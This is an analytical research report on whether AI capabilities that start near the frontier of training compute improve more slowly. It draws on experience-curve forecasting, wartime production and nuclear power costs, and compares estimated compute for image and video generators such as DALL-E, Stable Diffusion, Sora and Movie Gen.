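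Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks tend to persist, so a good year often follows a good year. They allowed for this by adding one constant, which they set to 0.63 to match the observed errors. Estimating the constant from the individual records gave only 0.25, so some of the agreement comes from tuning. Still, a single value worked at every horizon from one to twenty years, which tuning did not guarantee.

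They also found that forecasts kept improving with longer histories, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window for which they show results. The gains were about as large as they would be if each technology had a constant underlying rate of improvement. If technologies commonly slowed down as they matured, the older data should have made the forecasts worse. This evidence suggests that most of the technologies in the sample did not slow much over the decades covered.

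However, the sample leans towards technologies that improved steadily. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, crude oil and refined sugar. A forecaster in the past would not have known which technologies would stall. Even the remaining 53 tended to improve a little more slowly than forecast at long horizons, though the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

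These error sizes make the test on a single modality look very weak. The two rules' forecasts differ by a factor of 2.3 four years after catch-up ends. If video generation costs were as volatile as transistor costs (s = 0.24), a forecast based on three yearly changes would typically miss by a factor of about 2.1. If they were as volatile as DRAM costs, it would miss by a factor of 3.2. Allowing for runs of good and bad years makes both errors larger. So if progress in video slowed after it reached the frontier, the slowdown would probably look like ordinary bad luck, and the absence of a slowdown could also be luck. A convincing test would need many modalities, or a measure of progress much less noisy than these costs.

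If Wright's law is true, slower growth in experience reduces one source of error in its forecasts. The forecaster multiplies any error in the estimated exponent by future growth in experience, so with less growth it adds less to the forecast error. In the formula of Lafond and colleagues, if experience grew smoothly in the past, the t²/n term is multiplied by the square of the ratio of future to past logarithmic growth rates. When compute growth drops from 9.5x to 5x a year, the term halves, and the squared error in the four-year example falls from 9.3s² to about 6.7s².

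### What wartime factories showed

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American military production during the Second World War, which rose sharply, levelled off and then fell. This uneven growth makes wartime production the best historical data for separating the effect of experience from the effect of time. Battlefield needs drove most of the orders, so it is also less likely that low prices caused the high production.

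Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously, whereas Goddard's rule predicts that it would rise as output fell. In Mishina's earlier study of the B-17, productivity gains ended once Boeing scaled production down, but this finding did not generalise to the much larger collection of wartime products.

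The study used three datasets: 152 monthly records of labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles, the unit costs of more than 500 products at two dates each, and price indices for seven branches of military procurement. For each dataset, it estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with a steady time trend shared by all products.

| Dataset | Learning rate, no time trend | Learning rate, with time trend | Share of cost decline due to time trend |
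|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Overall, experience and the time trend each explain about half of the decline. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. An ordinary experience curve can also overstate learning. In the table's two datasets that measure cost instead of labour, the learning rate falls by more than 40% once the analysis allows for time.

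The labour estimates are more robust than the contract price estimates. Giving each branch of procurement its own time trend eliminated the effect of experience on contract prices, although the margins of error were too wide to rule out the original estimate. The labour results held up under the same change. Different assumptions about how much experience factories had before the war also changed the split between experience and the time trend, often in favour of the trend, but the trend's share stayed below about 70% under plausible assumptions. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas AI developers replace theirs every year or so.

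If AI progress depends equally on experience and calendar time, starting at large scale should still slow it, but only by about half as much as Wright's law implies. In the earlier example, cost would fall by about 46% a year after catch-up, roughly midway between the two rules' forecasts. This smaller slowdown would be even harder to detect in four years of data from one modality.

### Rules against experts

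Many forecasts of technology costs come from asking experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared experts' forecasts with forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law for six energy technologies. The paper generated the rules' forecasts as of various past years and checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The rules' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the rules' ranges, so the experts seem to have remained more confident.

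Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as policies and markets shifted in favour of clean technology. A rule that extends past trends can't anticipate such a change. Farmer and Lafond found a small bias in the opposite direction at long horizons, where progress was slower than forecast. There is therefore no standard correction from past technologies to apply to a forecast for video.

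The rules need historical data, which a new capability doesn't have. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, notes that expert judgement is often the only information available for emerging technologies. Sievert and co-authors (2024) combined expert judgement with historical data. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it needs customising for each site, then matched the answers to the learning rates of comparable past technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that when they checked this method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. Three technologies make a small test, and wide ranges overlap more easily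 than narrow ones, but the approach could suit video, which has a short record of costs and whose complexity experts could judge.

Forecasters also have to decide which experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water, and varies how much one design or region is assumed to learn from another. The projections differ materially even when they all use the same learning rate. A forecast for video generation likewise depends on how much of the experience with images the analyst counts toward it.

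### Grading the 2013 solar forecast

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used costs from 1977 to 2009 and Moore's form to forecast that electricity from residential solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, their first target year, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the expected size of the error and is not a confidence interval, so an outcome somewhat outside it would not be surprising.

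The forecast was for solar systems on homes. The paper noted that industrial-scale solar power cost about two-thirds as much, so its forecast for large installations would have been about 4 cents. The average cost of electricity from new solar farms in 2020 was 5.7 cents, about 40% higher, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Power Generation Costs 2020 Summary*. Comparing the residential forecast directly with that average makes the forecast look much more accurate.

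Home solar systems fell further short of the forecast. *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems*, from the US energy laboratory NLR, reports that American home systems in early 2020 were 93% of the way to a target of 10 cents. They therefore still cost more than 10 cents, which was at least two-thirds above the central forecast and near or past the top of the range. Costs elsewhere varied widely. PV Tech's *Wave of research bolsters case of renewable investments in post-COVID era* (2020) includes IRENA figures of 6.3 to 26.5 cents for rooftop systems on homes and businesses in 2019. Some of the gap between forecast and actual costs may come from comparing dollars of different years. Overall, the forecast was too optimistic by roughly its allowed error of a factor of two.

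Part of the error came from the forecast's starting point. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009, and because the method used an average trend line, its forecast for the next year was far below the last observed cost. This seemed reasonable because industry experts expected the rise to be brief. A forecast that started from the latest cost, as Farmer and Lafond's method does, would have been higher.

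The forecast rate of decline, by contrast, was too slow, at least for solar farms. A fall from 6 cents in 2020 to 2 cents in 2030 implies about 10% a year, but the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 17% a year between 2010 and 2020. Over the same decade, installed solar capacity rose from 42 to 714 gigawatts, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every three. Under Wright's law, unlike Moore's, costs fall faster when production grows faster. But growth in capacity sped up by only about a fifth, while costs fell about 70% faster than forecast, so production alone can't explain the difference. The comparison is also rough because solar farms differ from rooftop panels.

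The forecast for 2030 is 2 cents for homes, or about 1.3 cents for solar farms by the same two-thirds rule. New solar farms averaged 4.3 cents in 2024 (IRENA, 2025). To reach 1.3 cents by 2030, their cost would have to fall by about 18% a year, but between 2020 and 2024 it fell by only about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation. The central forecast will probably be too optimistic again, though the range of 0.4 to 11 cents covers almost any plausible outcome.

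## Did older technologies that started large improve more slowly?

A hindcast extrapolates from a single technology's record, so we need to compare technologies with each other to find out whether starting large slows progress. The answer depends on what "large" means.

Starting large can mean that each unit is large. A nuclear reactor takes years to build and costs billions of dollars, while a factory can make solar panels by the thousand. Starting large can also mean that the producer already has a lot of experience, as an aircraft maker does when it begins a model similar to its last one. A technology can start large in only one of these senses, as a new phone charger does when it is a tiny unit from an industry that has already made billions of them.

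A giant training run resembles the reactor because it is a single expensive project and each developer finishes only a few a year. Most of the historical evidence concerns unit size, so it is relevant to how much compute the first video models used but has little bearing on how much their makers already knew.

### Do small units learn faster?

Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, collected published learning rates for 41 technologies, from household appliances to hydroelectric dams, and compared them with the typical power of one unit. On their fitted line, the learning rate falls by about 1.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in unit size. The average rate is above 17% per doubling for technologies under 10 kilowatts and below 11% for those over 100 megawatts. Solar panels (23%) and lithium-ion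 batteries for electronics (30%) have some of the highest rates. Hydroelectric power and pumped hydroelectric storage have the largest units and the lowest rates, at 1% and −2%.

Twenty doublings would take a technology from one megawatt installed to about a million. Over that growth, a technology with an 11% learning rate would end up more than four times as expensive as one with a 17% rate that started at the same cost.

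If FLOP in a training run played the role of megawatts in a power plant, which is a guess, a video generator that started with 100 times the compute of an image generator would have a learning rate about three percentage points lower. At 17% instead of 20%, ten doublings would leave cost at about 16% of its starting level instead of 11%. This effect is modest and much smaller than the scatter around the fitted line, because unit size accounts for only 22% of the variation in learning rates.

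Even that 22% may not be an effect of size. The 18 technologies that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, have an average learning rate of 20%, compared with 10% for the 12 that supply it. The technologies that use energy also have the smallest units, so the trend could reflect other differences between the two groups. Sweerts and colleagues note that fitting each group separately casts doubt on the comparison. The studies they drew on also calculated learning rates in different ways and covered technologies at different stages of maturity.

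Another problem is that most learning rates for energy technologies are based on cumulative capacity, which mixes the effect of building more units with the effect of building bigger ones. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, tried to separate the two. They call technologies "granular" if their units are small, cheap and numerous, and "lumpy" if they are large and expensive. As well as ordinary learning rates, they calculated how much cost fell with each doubling of the number of units, after removing the savings from making each unit bigger. Granular technologies learned faster by both measures, and unit size accounted for 33% of the variation in learning rates in each case.

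The reported statistics imply samples of about 31 technologies for the ordinary measure and about 15 for the corrected one. Two of the lumpy technologies, nuclear power and the scrubbers that remove sulphur from power-station exhaust, have learning rates well below zero. In a sample of 15, these two could account for much of the slope.

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) reviewed experience rates for low-carbon technologies. They explained the differences by how complex each technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than by size. The review covered 12 technologies, according to a summary from Malhotra's university, IIT Delhi (*New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation*, 2020). Engineers can't easily simulate a very complex technology or test it in a laboratory, so they have to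 learn from slow real-world deployment. When a technology is heavily customised, much of what they learn in one place doesn't apply in the next.

Nuclear plants are large, complex and customised, so we can't tell from them which of the three slows learning. AI models could help separate these factors. A video generator is large and complex, but a developer can test it in a laboratory and sell the same model to everyone.

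### French nuclear power

French nuclear power is the best-documented case of a large technology that got more expensive. Between the early 1970s and about 2000, the state utility EDF built 58 reactors of the same basic kind, with stable regulation and hardly any effective public opposition. The number of reactors built doubled a little over three times between the sixth and the 58th, so at a 20% learning rate the cost per kilowatt should have fallen by about half.

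*The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) found that construction cost per kilowatt rose by a factor of about 2.5 after inflation across individual reactors, or nearly 3 if the last four are included. Operating costs stayed flat. EDF had not published costs for individual reactors, so Grubler estimated them by using a model to divide its total yearly spending among the reactors under construction.

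In 2012, the French national audit office published the actual cost of each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used these records and found that costs rose only about 1.5 times from the first reactors to the last. The table gives cost per kilowatt relative to the first series. The audit figures are simple averages over the pairs of reactors listed in the paper.

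| Series | Reactors | Typical size (MW) | Construction time (months) | Relative cost, Grubler | Relative cost, audit records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 126 | 2.2–2.7 | 1.7 |

Grubler's estimates agree closely with the audit records for the first 42 reactors and diverge only for the last 16. Few reactors were under construction by the 1990s, so any spending that Grubler's model misassigned would have heavily distorted their estimated costs. The two sources differ most on Civaux, the last plant. Grubler estimated that its second reactor was by far the most expensive in the programme, but in the audit records Civaux cost about a quarter less than Chooz, the other N4 plant. The figure of 1.5 also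 depends on which plants are compared, since Chooz cost nearly twice as much as the first pair.

Both accounts find that costs rose in France, but they disagree about why. Grubler blames growing complexity, as EDF moved to larger reactors, replaced American components with French ones and finally adopted an entirely new design. He suggests that this may be intrinsic to large, complex technologies, and calls the rise in costs "negative learning".

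Escobar Rangel and Lévêque agree that larger reactors cost more per megawatt, but they found that costs fell as EDF repeated a design. Each additional reactor of the same type was associated with costs about 0.6% lower, or roughly 10% over the longest series, while each additional reactor of any type was associated with costs about 1.2% higher. They also found that reactors with better safety records cost more, whereas Grubler thought safety improvements had played only a small part.

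The 10% saving is uncertain. Reactor size, total experience and construction time rose together, and an ordinary regression on the 29 pairs found no significant effect for any of them. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque got significant results only by combining the correlated variables. Costs also varied a lot between sites. The first four reactors at Gravelines cost about 30% less per megawatt than the four at Tricastin, although all eight were the same type.

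Other countries had different experiences. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, pointed out that the reactors in earlier studies were nearly all in the United States and France and made up only 26% of those built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. They collected costs for 349 reactors in several countries. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that these were "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. This matters for France, because a reactor that takes 126 months to build accrues far more interest than one that takes 63.

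Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, also used overnight costs and found that they rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable. The researchers attribute China's success mainly to stable regulation and domestically made components, some of which cost half as much as imports. They add that South Korea cut costs with a similar approach.

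So large units do not have to get more expensive. But even in China, reactor costs stayed roughly flat for two decades while the country built most of its 58 operating reactors, whereas solar panels became much cheaper as more were built.

### Why interdependent parts slow learning

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) gives a mathematical account of how complexity could slow learning. In the simplest case, a technology has one part, whose cost lies between 0 and 1. Each attempt to improve the part draws a new cost at random from that range, and the new version is kept only if it is cheaper. Improvements get rarer as the part gets cheaper. When the cost has fallen to 0.1, only one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success halves the cost on average. After t attempts the average cost is 1 / (1 + t), so once t is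 large, each doubling of attempts roughly halves it.

Now suppose that changing one part also changes the costs of others, so that each attempt redraws the costs of d parts at once. The maker keeps the change only if their total cost falls. When costs are already low, all d draws have to be low together, which is much less likely than one low draw. The cost of the whole technology then follows

C(t) = C(0) (1 + t / t₀)^(−1/(γd))

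Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part, and t₀ sets how long the slow early phase lasts. With γ = 1, the learning rate is 50% if parts are independent (d = 1), 29% if d = 2, 21% if d = 3 and 7% if d = 10. The common figure of about 20% corresponds to d = 3, where each part affects two others.

In the model, having more parts lengthens the slow early phase but doesn't change the eventual learning rate. This matters for the evidence on unit size because Wilson and colleagues measured complexity by counting parts, and found that more expensive end-use technologies have many more of them. According to the model, those extra parts would slow learning permanently only if each part also affected more of the others.

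The formula also has the same shape as the Stanford-B curve for inherited experience, with t₀ in place of the inherited units. A design with many parts would therefore produce an experience curve that starts out shallow, so a shallow start is not proof that the producer began with a lot of experience.

In real designs, parts differ in how many other parts they affect. The part that is hardest to improve then limits how fast the whole technology improves and comes to make up most of its cost. If there is only one such bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly. Three or four years of video development could fall entirely within one of those flat periods.

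In the model, the learning rate does not fall as attempts accumulate. A large start would slow learning per doubling only if larger systems were more interdependent, as Grubler believes roughly happened with reactors. It is unclear whether video models are more interdependent than image models. A change that improves motion in a video model may well spoil faces or lighting, but changes to an image model can have unwanted side effects too.

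Producers in the model try changes at random and remember nothing from earlier attempts, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. They proposed testing the model by mapping how the parts of real technologies depend on each other, but the 2009 version of the paper does not do so. The test would be difficult because γ is hard to measure separately from d.

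### Comparing technologies by starting experience

The evidence on unit size does not show whether technologies that began with more experience improved more slowly. The closest result is from Sweerts and colleagues, who found little or no relation between a technology's cumulative installed capacity and its learning rate. This finding counts somewhat against the idea that each doubling brings less improvement at large scale, because the technologies with the most capacity should then have learned more slowly. But they used total capacity rather than capacity at the start, and a gigawatt of refrigerators represents a very different amount of experience from a gigawatt of dams.

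Their result doesn't show whether doublings arrive more slowly or catch-up ends sooner, since neither would change the learning rate. Testing those possibilities would require comparing, across technologies, how fast experience grew with how fast cost fell each year. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which Nagy and colleagues used for their hindcasts, has the right kind of data. If Wright's law holds and exponents are similar across technologies, those whose experience grew faster should have improved faster each year. Under the generalised Moore's law, there should be no such relation.

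Three technologies from the earlier hindcasts illustrate the comparison. Experience grew by 0.7% a year for milk, about 26% for solar panels and about 81% for transistors. Their costs improved by about 2%, 11% and 40% a year, respectively. Wright's law predicts this order, but three familiar examples prove little. Lower prices could also have caused some of the growth in production. An analyst could reduce this problem by using the growth of experience in the first half of each record to predict improvement in the second half.

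The effect of starting experience is harder to test. Many records begin long after production did. To fill in the missing years, Lafond and colleagues set every technology's inherited stock at q₀ / g. This is exactly the threshold for a large start, so no technology can exceed it. A proper test would need independent figures for production before each record begins.

### What happens after a pause?

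A technology can also start large because unused capacity has built up. If chips keep getting cheaper while nobody trains a certain kind of model, the first developer to try can skip several doublings. AI researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. It should produce a jump when work begins, then slower progress once it is used up.

French nuclear construction paused in this way, and costs rose afterwards. EDF finished the last of its 58 reactors, at Civaux, around 2000 and began the next one, at Flamanville, in 2007. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque put Flamanville's expected cost in 2011 at about €3,650 per kilowatt, nearly three times that of Civaux. The estimate has since grown, and Liu and colleagues report that a 2025 review by French auditors put the overnight cost at more than $10,000 per kilowatt. The pause may not be the main reason for the increase, because Flamanville also has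 a new and larger design.

Grubler describes an effect that management researchers call "forgetting by not doing", which could explain part of the rise. The standard example is Lockheed's TriStar airliner, whose costs went up when production swung up and down.

China's reactor costs look more like the result of an overhang. China began by importing reactors that other countries had spent decades developing, and its costs halved within a few years and then levelled off. A reserve of unused knowledge would produce this pattern. But so would a switch to cheaper domestic components, which is Liu and colleagues' explanation, because a country can replace its imports only once.

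The two reactor programmes are weak evidence about whether a compute overhang would produce a jump in AI capabilities, because reactors are not a close match for computing hardware. Workers and suppliers hold the know-how to build reactors, and they lose it or leave when there is nothing to build. Chips, however, keep improving during a pause in one kind of AI because other customers keep buying them.

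### How far does a training run resemble a power plant?

Wilson and colleagues attribute the advantage of small units to producers making more of them, which gives more chances to learn. By that reasoning, large training runs should be a poor way to learn. Developers rarely train the same model twice, so nearly every run is the first of its type, and any learning in the French nuclear program happened only among reactors of the same type.

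But a utility that wants a second reactor has to pay for almost the whole thing again, while a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost from the first day. Nuclear experience curves track the cost of these repeat reactors. The site works, supply chains and local rules that made them expensive have no real counterpart in copying a model. The improvement from one training run to the next is in the design.

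Developers can also test design ideas on small models before committing to a large run, whereas nobody can learn much about building a 1,500-megawatt reactor from one a thousandth of the size. If lessons from small runs apply to large ones, much of the learning in AI happens in small, cheap runs, even for a capability whose final models are very large. But if some problems appear only at full scale, developers get just a few chances a year to learn about them, and AI is more like reactors.

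A popular video service generates millions of clips, each of which uses computing time, so the price of a second of video could fall as quickly as the price of small, mass-produced goods while the quality of the best model improves more slowly.

Coal power may be a better parallel than nuclear. Wilson and colleagues report that larger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of US coal power between 1908 and 1970. According to Grubler, building bigger plants stopped lowering costs after the 1960s because the added complexity cancelled out the savings. A company that entered the industry in 1965 with the largest plants available would have started with low costs but missed the earlier decades of gains from scaling up.

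*Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* separates savings due to learning from savings due to scale, and finds that much of the fall in cost for several technologies came from scale. It concludes that simple experience curves may overestimate future savings for technologies approaching their maximum size. The same mistake is possible with AI. A learning rate per image generated, fitted to the years when image models' training runs were growing quickly, would include the gains from larger runs. It would therefore overestimate how fast video models already near the frontier will improve. However, coal plants reached a size beyond which building bigger no longer lowered costs, while the largest AI training runs are still growing.

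## How much compute did image and video generators start with, and how fast has it grown?

The hypothesis holds only if image generators started far below the frontier and then caught up, and video generators started close to it. Published figures give some support to the claim about video. They give less support to the claim about images, because the image generators with known compute have fallen further behind the frontier since 2021.

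### The figures, model by model

Few developers say how much compute their image or video generators used. The table lists some of the better-documented generators. "Disclosed" means the developer reported a total, and "estimated" means someone worked it out from the hardware or the model's design. "Speculative" is Epoch AI's label for its least certain estimates. The last two columns compare each model with the largest run up to that model's date in Epoch's chart of language and vision models.

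| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Largest run to date | Share of largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | | | |
| University of Amsterdam generator | Dec 2013 | 4.8 × 10^14 | Estimated | 2.6 × 10^18 | 0.02% |
| ImageGPT | Jun 2020 | 8 × 10^21 | Estimated | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Berkeley diffusion model | 2020–21 | 7.8 × 10^19 | Estimated | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.03% |
| DALL-E | Jan 2021 | 4 × 10^22 | Estimated | 3.1 × 10^23 | 13% |
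| Stable Diffusion 1 | Aug 2022 | 5 × 10^22 | Estimated | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Feb 2024 | Under 10^23 | Disclosed | 5 × 10^25 | Under 0.2% |
| **Video** | | | | | |
| NÜWA (also makes images) | Nov 2021 | 7.2 × 10^21 | Estimated | 2 × 10^24 | 0.4% |
| Sora | Feb 2024 | Over 10^25 | Speculative | 5 × 10^25 | Over 20% |
| Movie Gen | Oct 2024 | 1.6 × 10^24 or just under 10^25 | Figures conflict | 5 × 10^25 | 3% or just under 20% |
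| Veo 2 | Dec 2024 | Over 10^25 | Speculative | 5 × 10^25 | Over 20% |
| Seaweed-7B | Apr 2025 | 7 × 10^23 | Estimated | 3.5 × 10^26 | 0.2% |
| Veo 3 | May 2025 | Over 10^25 | Speculative | 3.5 × 10^26 | Over 3% |
| Kling, Seedance, Grok Imagine | 2026 | Not disclosed | None | At least 5 × 10^26 | Unknown |

The DALL-E figure comes from counting operations. OpenAI's 2021 paper describes a model with 12 billion parameters that trained for 430,000 steps on 1,024 captioned images per step, each split into up to 1,280 pieces. At six operations per parameter per piece, the total is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. For Stable Diffusion 1, the developers reported 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the share Epoch assumes, the total is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

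The same method works for Seaweed-7B, a ByteDance video model. Its developers reported 665,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of the environmental footprint of AI video. This is one of the few such figures for a commercial video model. None of the providers in the study disclosed the compute behind a closed model, so the row for 2026 is empty.

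Epoch AI has published two very different figures for Movie Gen: 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in its chart, and "slightly under" 10^25 in its list of models above that threshold. The gap may come from assumptions about chip speed. Coignion and colleagues estimate that training a frontier video model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Movie Gen, uses 1,800 megawatt-hours. At an H100's rated power, this is about 2.6 million chip-hours, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed and 2.7 × 10^24 at 30% of peak. Epoch AI does not give this explanation, and Coignion and colleagues drew partly on its database, so their energy estimate is not an independent check.

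The shares for 2020 and 2021 may also be slightly too high because Epoch's chart leaves out game-playing systems. These were the first systems to pass 10^23 FLOP, in 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024).

### Where did each modality start?

Sora was probably the first video generator to attract wide attention. If Epoch's estimate is right, video started less than fivefold below the frontier in compute. DALL-E was the first text-to-image system to attract wide attention, and it used about an eighth of GPT-3's compute, so by this measure images started only slightly lower than video. But most people first used an image generator in 2022, when Stable Diffusion 1 came out about 50-fold below the frontier. If images are counted from then, the contrast with video is close to the one in the worked example of catch-up, where one modality started 100-fold below the frontier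 and the other fourfold below.

The result reverses if we date video from NÜWA, an early research model, and images from DALL-E. Images then started large and video started small. NÜWA, which Microsoft Research and Peking University published in November 2021, could generate both images and short videos. It used about 280 times less compute than the largest run of its time. NÜWA is the nearest substitute for the best-known text-to-video models of 2022, Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video, because Epoch's chart doesn't include them.

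That comparison mixes a research model with a famous one, though. At the research stage, image generation started lower still, with the Berkeley diffusion model, an ancestor of most current image generators, about 4,000-fold below the frontier. Epoch dates the model to 2021 and the paper first appeared in 2020, but GPT-3 was the largest run in the chart on both dates. Images started lower than video at both stages, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which models are compared.

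OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compares the original Sora to GPT-1, the company's first large language model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI also thought that Sora 2, released 19 months later, might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video". GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, and GPT-3.5 used 2.6 × 10^24, about 140,000 times as much, four and a half years later. If the first Sora used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same increase would take video past 10^30, nearly 3,000 times the largest run in Epoch's chart. Video therefore can't follow the same path in compute, though OpenAI's analogy may be a fair description of quality.

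### Vision models after 2020

The AI models most similar to image generators are vision models, though most of them recognise pictures instead of making them. Before 2020, their training compute kept pace with that of language models. In late 2019, the largest vision model in Epoch's chart, Noisy Student, used 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, against 3.3 × 10^22 for the largest language model, T5. Language models' compute then grew faster, which Epoch attributes to the success of the transformer, the design behind most of them. The largest vision model in early 2023, ViT-22B, used 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-4, released a month later, used about 110 times as much.

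Standalone vision models never caught up, and developers instead built vision into large general models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. In Epoch's October 2024 list of 221 models above 10^23 FLOP, 198 were language models, 30 of which also handled images.

Video generation is an exception. Even at the lower figure, Movie Gen used about eight times as much compute as ViT-22B, an image-recognition model, and far more than any other purely visual model in the chart.

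Image generation has since moved into general models too. The image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 is part of GPT-4o, a general model that Epoch estimates was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting all of that as image compute would suggest that image generation had jumped almost to the frontier, but counting none of it would leave out one of the most popular image generators. Training on text presumably helped GPT-4o make images, but nobody has published how much.

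### How fast has compute grown?

Each growth rate in the next table is calculated from only two models. The last column shows how fast the frontier grew over the same period.

| Modality | From | To | Years | Growth per year | Frontier growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Amsterdam generator, 2013 | DALL-E, 2021 | 7.0 | 13x | 5.2x |
| Images | DALL-E, 2021 | Stable Diffusion 3, 2024 | 3.1 | At most 1.3x | 5.1x |
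| Video | NÜWA, 2021 | Movie Gen, 2024 | 2.9 | 6.6x or just under 13x | 3.1x |
| Video | Sora, 2024 | Veo 3, 2025 | 1.3 | Unknown | 4.7x |

Image generation went through a period of catch-up growth before 2021, when few people outside the field were paying attention. From DALL-E to Stable Diffusion 3, compute rose at most 2.5-fold, while compute at the frontier rose about 160-fold. Even if the DALL-E estimate is three times the true value, compute for image generation grew no more than 1.9x a year over that period.

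Stable Diffusion may be a poor guide to the compute behind the best image generators. Its developer, Stability AI, had far less money than OpenAI or Google, neither of which disclosed the compute used for its later image models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 survey provides a looser limit. It found no image generator that it believed to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and noted that Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards even though its developer probably lacked the resources for a run of that size. If an undisclosed model had been just below that threshold, image compute would have grown about 3.4x a year since DALL-E. Frontier compute grew almost 5x a year over the same period, and Epoch estimates that compute for notable AI models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010. Leaving aside general models such as GPT-4o, image generators have probably been falling further behind the frontier in compute for years.

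The hypothesis attributes the rapid progress in image generation to rapid growth in compute, but most of the improvement that the public noticed came after that growth had slowed. Much of that improvement must have come from better methods, better data or larger budgets at companies that publish nothing.

Compute for video generators grew faster than the frontier from 2021 to 2024, whichever Movie Gen figure is right, but the rate is very uncertain. If the two estimates behind the 6.6x yearly rate are each off by a factor of 3 in opposite directions, their ratio is off by a factor of 9. Over 2.9 years, that means the yearly rate could be anywhere from 3x to 14x. With errors of a factor of 10 each, the range would be 1.3x to 33x.

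The period since Sora matters most for the hypothesis, but it lacks reliable compute estimates. Epoch gives only a lower limit for Sora and Veo 3, and its speculative entries can be off by a factor of 30. Two such errors in opposite directions would make the ratio between the models wrong by a factor of 900, so compute could have fallen or grown by a large factor. Movie Gen and Seaweed-7B both came out after Sora and apparently used less compute, but their developers had different budgets and aims.

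Frontier training runs kept growing, so a modality that started large could stay near the frontier only if developers kept funding larger runs. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was seven times as large as the previous largest run in the table and the first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10^26 FLOP. On current trends, Epoch expects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027. A video model trained with 10^25 FLOP had a fifth of the compute of the largest run at the end of 2024, and a fiftieth by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out. Unless Veo 3 was much larger than Epoch's lower limit, video again had a lot of room for catch-up growth within 18 months of Sora's debut.

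### A circular argument

The case that video generators started at large scale depends mostly on Sora and Veo 2. Epoch placed both above 10^25 FLOP because their output was better than Movie Gen's and their developers had more hardware. Epoch also assumed that video models released within a year of Movie Gen with worse output had used less compute than Movie Gen, and left them off the list.

This is a sensible way to guess which models might fall under a regulation, but the estimates can't show that compute drives quality. The method would give the same result if OpenAI had found a better way to train video models with half of Meta's compute.

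The Movie Gen discrepancy makes the problem worse. If Movie Gen used just under 10^25 FLOP, a better model plausibly used more than 10^25. But if it used 1.6 × 10^24, a better model could have used less than 10^25, and the only remaining reason to put Sora and Veo 2 above that level is that their developers could afford it. Sora could then have started at a few per cent of the frontier, much like Stable Diffusion 1.

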